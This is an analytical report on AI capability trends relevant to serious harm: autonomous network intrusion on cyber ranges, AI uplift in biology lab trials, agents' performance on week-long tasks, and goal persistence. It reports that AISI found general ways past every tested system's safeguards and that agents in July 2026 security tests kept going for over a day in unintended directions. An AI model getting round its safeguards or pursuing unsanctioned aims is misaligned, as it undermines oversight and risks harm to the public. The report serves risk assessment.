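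In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate and found that the time horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period.

Before Mythos Preview, then, any head start AI had in hacking over other computer work was not obviously widening. The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months is within AISI's margin of error, and if it is real, AI was improving faster at software than at hacking.

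Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above the trend line. On a trend like AISI's, Epoch AI's seven months amount to one and a half doublings, or nearly a threefold increase in task length. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data only shortens the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. AI's hacking ability may have begun to improve faster than its software ability in general. AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models' results are a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

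Part of the problem is that the test suite no longer has hard enough tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it completed the sixth after AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If a model never fails, we can't tell how long a task would have to be before it started failing, so its time horizon could be a little over 12 hours or many times that. The token limit also lowers the estimates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit.

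These time horizons can badly mislead someone trying to predict when AI will complete a long chain of attack steps. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The Last Ones, a cyber range, takes an expert about 20 hours, which is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, AI would need 29 months to reach that length. Mythos Preview finished the range after about six months.

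Much of the discrepancy arises because the forecast uses an 80% success rate, while Mythos Preview finished only 3 runs in 10. On a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.86, the value in the earlier worked example, tasks that a system completes 30% of the time are about 13 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. That difference accounts for 3.7 of the doublings and cuts the forecast to about 12 months. The range's token budget, which was 40 times larger, and the jump that Epoch AI identified could plausibly explain the rest. The 12 months is a rough figure because AISI's curve may be steeper or flatter. But a forecaster who assumes that attackers can first use an ability when systems reach 80% success will be late, possibly by more than a year.

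### When a chain becomes one step

Under the one-day limit on a decisive step, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy count as single steps, because its median run took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the same network took almost two days, so it counts as a chain. The intrusion went from a chain to a single step mostly because the newer model was faster.

For someone trying to misuse the model, a cyberattack is better described as one step than as a long chain. A group that can state a goal in the evening and control a network the next day doesn't care how many steps lay in between. It also needs fewer skilled people than a group that buys an exploit and does everything else itself. In the 2025 espionage campaign, however, people still approved each major move. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but it expects a person steering the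 model could do better than the model alone.

The evidence favours the view that depth and persistence advance together, up to a point. Models completed chains of dozens of steps within a year of first solving expert-level single exercises. Models that could solve the hard problems in Zero Energy could also string them together, and GPT-6 Astra's runs lasted days. These runs required persistence because the models had to remember what they had learned about one system and apply it to another.

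The models needed only the easiest kind of persistence on the cyber range, because they got quick feedback, could retry without penalty, and worked on a network that never changed. The four-week test lasts about 16 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run and wrecks the plan partway through, so success on a range is weak evidence of how a model would do on that test.

Taking over a fictional research company is also far from causing harm above California's figures. Cooling Tower, the range closest to physical harm, involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, again with no defenders. Many smaller attacks could also add up to that much harm. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand networks as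 weak as Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, and an average of $1 million in damage at each would total $1 billion. That assumes that the result carries over to a thousand different networks and that no defender notices, neither of which Zero Energy tested.

AISI's next version of the range should help separate the parts of an attack by letting models start either outside the network or with a foothold inside it. If models do nearly as well from outside, the whole intrusion will count as one step for anyone with access to them. If they mostly fail from outside, getting in will still be the hard part, and AI will help groups that already have a way in, or can buy one, far more than groups that don't. AISI also plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which would test the skill on which GPT-6 Astra had barely improved.

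## Does a biological threat turn on one piece of expert help?

The other standard example of a decisive step comes from biology, where a team's experiment keeps failing at the same stage. A specialist who has seen that failure before might solve the problem in one answer, and an AI system with the same knowledge might do so in a minute.

Sceptics doubt that biological projects depend on a single answer. People have to obtain equipment and supplies, learn hands-on laboratory skills, and repeat an experiment many times before it succeeds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) states, "Access to biological knowledge is only one part of a biorisk chain."

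How many steps someone needs help with depends on what they can already do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, looks at individuals and very small groups who want to cause an epidemic. They face three technical barriers: identifying a suitable virus, making it in a laboratory, and planning an attack without getting caught. One answer might be enough for someone who has overcome two of these barriers and is stuck partway through the last, but it would fall far short for someone who still faces all three.

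### What takes years to learn

Much of the argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object to treating it as one big obstacle. They rank laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to acquire them:

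| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Diagnosis, the skill in the bottom row of the table, takes the longest to learn, but unlike manual skill, a written paragraph can convey it. If AI can supply the diagnosis, it saves its user years of training. This is the best argument that a biological threat could depend on a single piece of expert help.

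The same ranking also gives a reason to doubt this, because Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to harm needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, a lack of expert diagnosis isn't the main obstacle for most beginners. They would want something closer to coaching from an AI, with dozens of small corrections over several weeks. Each correction is a short task for the AI, while the beginner keeps the project going.

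### How good the single answers are

AISI tests models on open-ended questions about experiments that have gone wrong. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 44% on the biology questions. A model first beat these experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did. The best model scored a little over 80%, almost 90% higher than the experts' score.

Beginners often can't put a problem into words, so AISI also wrote test items that pair a photograph with a question a novice might ask about it. Experts scored between 42% and 64%, depending on the task. Models gave much worse advice than a PhD student would until mid-2025, when they overtook the experts here too. AI judges mark the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check the judges.

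The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025). Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover practical laboratory work and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions include an image. Each question offers several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. This makes the test hard even for specialists, who averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. According to METR (2026), it outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

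More recent results are hard to compare with that one. The Beam model ranks among the highest scorers, but only on the 107 questions that need no image. SecureBio published the newest independent assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on 2 December. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable across its biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Either progress in this kind of knowledge has slowed, or scores on the benchmarks are already too high to show further progress.

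Good answers from a model are useful only if a person can get them out of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured this with novices working at a computer. Those with AI scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for those with only the internet. Novices with AI did slightly better than the specialists had done in 2025 but a good deal worse than o3 had done by itself, though this comparison is loose because the questions and models may have differed. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%.

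AISI found something similar with written protocols. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Earlier models helped less. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a 2024 RAND study in which 45 people worked in groups to plan a biological attack on paper. The groups with AI did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet.

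In all of these tests, whoever wrote the question had already decided which facts matter, which weakens the tests as evidence about real laboratories. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks built from charts and images that scientists selected for their papers. Everyday work produces ambiguous images and contradictory observations, and a stuck team has to notice the right clue before anyone can interpret it.

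### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, provided a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

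The AI group used the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. All of these models are now more than a year old.

The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter of what they would be without it, or more than doubling them.

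So few people finished that we can learn little from the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures modestly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it does make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

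A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had studied the same question with ten beginners, too few to settle it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares the large trial with the computer-based study and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

AISI reports more positive results from its internal studies, saying that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the cell-growing task. AISI's Trends Report gives no numbers for its claim, so the 2025 trial is the better guide. A link between use and success also wouldn't show that the AI caused the success, since keen and able people may ask more questions.

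### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The trial seemed to prove the sceptics right. Models that beat virologists on written tests had barely helped beginners in the lab, and the obvious explanation was that the beginners lacked hands-on skill. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation, since a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

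In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, where participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces to join, a pure reasoning problem, before doing any laboratory work. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen the right pieces, yet only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from the laboratory work.

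But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong technique. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Much of what had looked like clumsiness was a mistake that one correct answer from an expert could have prevented, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

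A rough estimate from the trial's figures is that one correct answer would have raised the share of participants who finished all three core tasks from 5% to 11%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. Four of the actual 12 also completed the other two core tasks. If the same third of the 25 had done so, about eight of the 77 would have finished all three.

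One good answer might therefore have doubled the completion rate, but roughly nine out of ten people would still have failed at later steps. The estimate could be too high, because those who spotted the right pieces may also have been better at lab work. It could be too low, because a model that gives better advice on this step would probably do so on the others too.

The trial also didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. But they had about 156 hours of laboratory time and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined person could spend much longer.

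Automation could eventually shorten the physical part as well. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments, so the person making the request needs much less skill than usual. But for now AutoDNA mostly shifts the hands-on work to other people, who built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and its building blocks, not living cells or animals.

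### People who are nearly there

The strongest objection to the trial is that it tested novices, who needed more than one answer to succeed. A beginner who receives a perfect diagnosis may not understand it, and may not notice when the next one is wrong. Someone with years of training can ask a precise question, reject a bad suggestion and try a good one the same afternoon. The novices were near the bottom of CSIS's ladder, while a decisive step is by definition the last rung.

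Hong and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that benchmarks built from experts' questions, in experts' vocabulary, may overstate how useful AI is to beginners, who can't judge the answers. A researcher who helped run the trial writes in METR's post that the trial directly addressed only one threat, novices using AI to do work they otherwise couldn't. Testing whether AI helps expert teams with new designs will be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

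Experts already know a great deal, so they may have less to gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and not much new basic competence. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, and that experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to cross into an unfamiliar one. A single answer would probably help these two groups most, because they can use it and don't already have it.

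Righetti's risk model points to a similar group for a different reason, its size. Righetti assumes that AI becomes a competent laboratory coach and also helps plan an attack. The share of laboratory biologists with PhDs who could make a virus then rises from about 20% to 40%, and the share of people with science or engineering degrees who could do so rises from about 1% to 11%. Since there are roughly 150,000 of the biologists and 20 million of the graduates, AI adds 30,000 capable people in the first group and two million in the second. Righetti assumes that a biologist is about five times as likely to try, but most of the added risk still comes from the graduates. This result depends on AI coaching many people, so it has little bearing on the rare team that lacks only one fix.

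A trial closer to the question would recruit people with real laboratory experience, give them a harmless procedure with a hidden fault, and let a randomly chosen half consult an AI. It would measure how soon each group got the procedure working. Developers have begun to test related abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The design is sensible, but the test is very small.

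### What experts think the risk is

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already had.

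Taken literally, the experts' numbers implied a fivefold rise in risk, but other forecasters don't seem to have reasoned that way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's later survey of 77 people about the Active Site trial. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so the results don't contradict each other. One explanation is that the experts had imagined AI reaching such a score only alongside wider abilities, which o3 lacked.

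The 77 forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, 65 answered again: 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

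They would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded in a new trial and only 5% of those without. They don't expect that soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, about what the rough estimate above gives for correcting one kind of mistake. Newer models already avoid that mistake, so the 2026 forecast looks low.

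All of these probabilities are judgements about an event with no close precedent. In the second survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Righetti's model, which covers only lone attackers and tiny groups, gives 0.15% a year without AI help and about 1% with it, though the estimate with AI help could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 13%.

The experts in the 2025 study were more confident that protection would work. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make a dangerous virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also made their safeguards hard to get round and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If one answer is enough, the developers' safeguards are fragile because they have to hold every time. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a general way past the safeguards. For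 biological requests, that took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Screening doesn't depend on what the AI reveals, because a team with a perfect answer may still have to order the materials.

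## How well do AI systems do on work that would take people days or weeks?

AI systems have learned to break into networks where they can see at once whether a command has worked. Projects that last for weeks also include work that can't be checked so quickly, such as deciding whether an odd result is worth following up. People disagree about how much skill at quickly checked work carries over to this other work. If most of it does, long benchmark tasks are a good guide to when AI will be able to run a month-long project. If little of it does, AI could write exploits that would take a specialist weeks while still being years away from running such a project.

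### METR's tasks became too easy

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In February, METR, where Cotra now works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) described the January forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

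METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and gave its time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long, and METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at the current rate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR said the staff were not exaggerating when they called the Opus 4.6 measurement "extremely noisy".

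Time horizons also depend on the kind of task tested. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, most tasks in the range that then decided the best models' scores were hacking exercises and machine-learning jobs. OpenAI has said that it trains its coding models for such work. The post doesn't accuse anyone of training for METR's chart, but a company that improves its models at these tasks for ordinary commercial reasons will raise their time horizons even if they improve at nothing else.

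In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the chart with tasks that would take people far longer, along with some that call for judgement. Their main results, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, are that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the models had reached the top of Cotra's January range with six weeks of the year left.

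Early in the year, another LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at tenfold a year, which is also a doubling time of 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's figures haven't shown that slowdown so far.

Adding longer tasks meant relying on estimates for most of the human times in the new suite. The measured times are also biased, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people fail looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler calculated from the older data that counting the failed attempts would raise AI time horizons by 28 to 47%. That equals a few weeks to two months of progress, which hardly matters for a forecast about years.

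### Tasks that need judgement

METR had known for some time that automatic scoring overstates AI performance. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks in the original study. METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running a test on it, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to maintainers.

The November update tests judgement more directly, through the evaluation-design and philosophy tasks on which models did poorly. A program can't easily score an evaluation's design, because a good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing and resist cheating, and nobody can be sure it does until they have used it. METR's staff score the designs themselves, and they see improvement. A year ago every model was "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", according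 to Newsroom America.

Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but the grades have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them or say whether the next grade is six months or three years away. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

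Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, giving six recent models tasks that its staff do and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

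Preferring its own bad draft to someone else's good one would be particularly damaging for an agent in a long project, because it wouldn't notice that it had made a mistake. An agent that catches nine mistakes in ten can still finish long chains of steps. The general factor behind benchmark scores also seems to miss something about this kind of work, since two models that tied on the index turned out to be 17 points apart.

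Checking results takes effort even in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI released results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. That error came to light within a day, but a poor choice of research direction might not become apparent for months, and even then people could disagree about whether it had been poor.

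### When researchers delegate their own work

OpenAI's researchers now delegate a good deal of their daily work to agents, which provides another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the agents finish a delegated task without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the estimated rate doubled for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

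The last two rows of the table give rough time horizons. They come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
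| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The 50% figure is more reliable because it lies close to the data. The 80% horizon is extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of about 15 minutes, and small changes in the results move it a lot. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

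OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier instalment of the series published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures are consistent with this claim, which covers only well-defined tasks and doesn't specify a success rate. But they show how much less reliable the agents are on the jobs people actually give them.

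The type of work seems to matter more than its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The success rates for these two types of work differ by 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths of task. The inference result also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that AI is good at whatever a program can check, because a program can test whether inference code runs correctly and fast. Perhaps the agents struggled because the existing code is large and a newcomer has to know a lot about it, which is a problem for long projects of every kind.

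Researchers give the agents tasks they expect them to manage, so 46% probably overstates how well agents would do on a random sample of research work. But as researchers come to trust the agents, they hand over harder tasks, which lowers the success rate even while the agents are improving. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

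Based on Udinmwen's figures, if all the work were either inference coding or checks on training runs, moving a tenth of it from the first to the second would raise the overall success rate by more than five points, even if the agents stayed the same. Over 40% of the work would have to move to explain the whole 23-point rise, so better agents probably account for a good part of it.

The total amount of work that OpenAI's agents do is weak evidence of whether they can do long projects. By October, agents were running for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. But more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so much of this work was done in parallel. Four agents running for about 11 hours each would add up to the same total.

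In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. This is the best sign in OpenAI's material that the agents' judgement is improving too, although it rests on a few people's impressions of their own work.

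Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude itself supplies some of the ratings.

### Do benchmarks overstate real horizons by thirty times?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge METR's chart. Naam argues that any benchmark a machine can score favours clearly defined tasks over messy real work, even within computer science. Naam then compares two estimates of the 80% time horizon, one converted to METR's scale from a model's score on Epoch's index and the other based on the companies' own data on real tasks. The estimate from Epoch's index is 33 times the one from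 company data at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The figures in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times the company-data estimates, respectively.

Faisal puts the real-world horizons behind these ratios at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure matches the table. Multiplying Google's nine minutes by 41 gives a benchmark-based horizon of about six hours.

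Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. For the best model available on 1 September, the index implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google.

In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections from critics. They argue that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

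The index does seem to inflate the largest ratios. METR's November figure for the best models is about 40 hours at 50% success, and in its original study the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. That would put the 80% horizon at 7 to 10 hours, about a third of the 26.7 hours the index implies. Since 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure, Naam's central estimate for OpenAI must be about 12 minutes, and 7 to 10 hours is 33 to 50 times that. So the objection rules out the ratio of 133, but the remaining gap is about as large as the one Naam found by matching models.

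The success rate Naam chose also affects the size of the gap. At 50%, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data, if OpenAI's researchers were using models about as good as GPT-6 Astra. That gap is about half as big as the one at 80%.

Anthropic's lead can't plausibly explain much of the 33-fold gap. Closing it takes five doublings, which at METR's rate means Anthropic would have to be about 18 months ahead on real work. Epoch's test suggests that Anthropic's models are better at such work than their benchmark scores imply, by 17 points for Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the employee standard on every task. Naam fairly complains that Anthropic has published too little to settle the matter and made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a recent assessment of its research.

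Impossible tasks explain more of the gap. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in someone else's system, or to find an effect that doesn't exist, whereas METR designs its tasks to be solvable. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible regardless of length, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 to about 34 minutes, halving the gap to about 16-fold. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be 78 minutes and the gap about sevenfold. Nobody has published the true share, but 30% seems high for tasks that professionals choose to hand over.

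The two scales may also measure different people's time. METR times newcomers to a project and says its estimates probably overstate how long an expert who knew the project would need. If OpenAI's figures refer to its own researchers, who know their code well, then 16 minutes of their work could take a newcomer much longer. Kwa and colleagues found a 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to about twofold to sevenfold. With 15% of tasks also impossible, the gap could be threefold or could disappear.

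So Naam is right that METR's "working week" doesn't mean a week of an employee's work, and METR says the same. The claim that the chart is wrong by a factor of 33 is much weaker, because a large part of that factor probably comes from comparing a newcomer's hours with an insider's. The newcomer's hours are the relevant ones for an attacker breaking into an unfamiliar network. They are less relevant to a month-long project, because anyone three weeks into one has become an insider, and an AI would have to become one too.

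### Is the gap closing?

Agents are clearly getting better at real work, but they are improving faster at checkable work. Between March and October, the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's data grew 2.6-fold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's grew about 3.9-fold over the same period, so the ratio between the two grew by about half. Faisal reports that the gap Naam measured at 80% success roughly tripled after June. A fixed ratio between newcomers' and insiders' hours can't explain a growing gap. The gap could be growing because people are delegating harder tasks, or because agents really are progressing faster on checkable work.

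AI systems may also be improving faster on checkable work for reasons that don't improve their judgement. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, although this was not a controlled experiment. The Rundown AI points out that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

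AI agents can already do some very long tasks when the goal is clear. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a huge game, which would each take a person working alone many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. These examples support the earlier point that a task's length is not much of an obstacle when a program can test each part as the agent works.

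The forecast for when AI can complete a four-week project shifts by about two years depending on whether it uses METR's scale or OpenAI's. On METR's scale, going from a 40-hour horizon to the 160 hours of a four-week project takes two doublings, or about seven months, giving a date of mid-2027. Starting from the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's data and doubling every five months, it takes a little over six doublings, or about 31 months, giving a date of spring 2029. An exploit belongs on METR's scale because a program can test it. If a messy month-long project belongs on OpenAI's, AI would be able to take the decisive step in hacking about two years before it could complete such a project.

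That lead depends heavily on whether the project's 160 hours are a newcomer's or an insider's. If they are a newcomer's, an insider would need only 9 to 32 hours, and the wait on OpenAI's scale falls to between 10 and 19 months. The lead over an exploit of the same length would then be between three months and a year, and the two abilities would more or less count as arriving together. The five-month doubling time also comes from only two months of data, during which the mix of tasks changed.

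OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and giving the same sample to each new model. Changes in what researchers choose to delegate would then not affect the trend. If insiders and newcomers also timed themselves on some of those tasks, forecasters would know how to convert OpenAI's hours into METR's.

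## Have AI agents kept to one aim over days or weeks?

Time horizons measure how long tasks take people, so an AI can reach a time horizon of 40 hours by working for an afternoon. In a month-long project, an AI must also keep to the same aim through thousands of actions, several failed plans and long waits. Researchers have tested this by having models run simulated businesses and by trying to divert agents from their goals. Evidence also came from two incidents in July 2026, when agents in security tests kept going for more than a day in directions their testers hadn't intended.

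### A year behind a vending machine

Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. The job is easy at any given moment, but the agent has to keep doing it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first version, from 2025, every model had some runs that went wrong and never recovered. Results varied widely between runs, and the collapses had no clear link to the limit on how much text a model can attend to at once, so simple forgetting doesn't seem to explain them.

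The current version is harder. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulated year includes suppliers who act in bad faith, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds. An agent works through many millions of tokens over the year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

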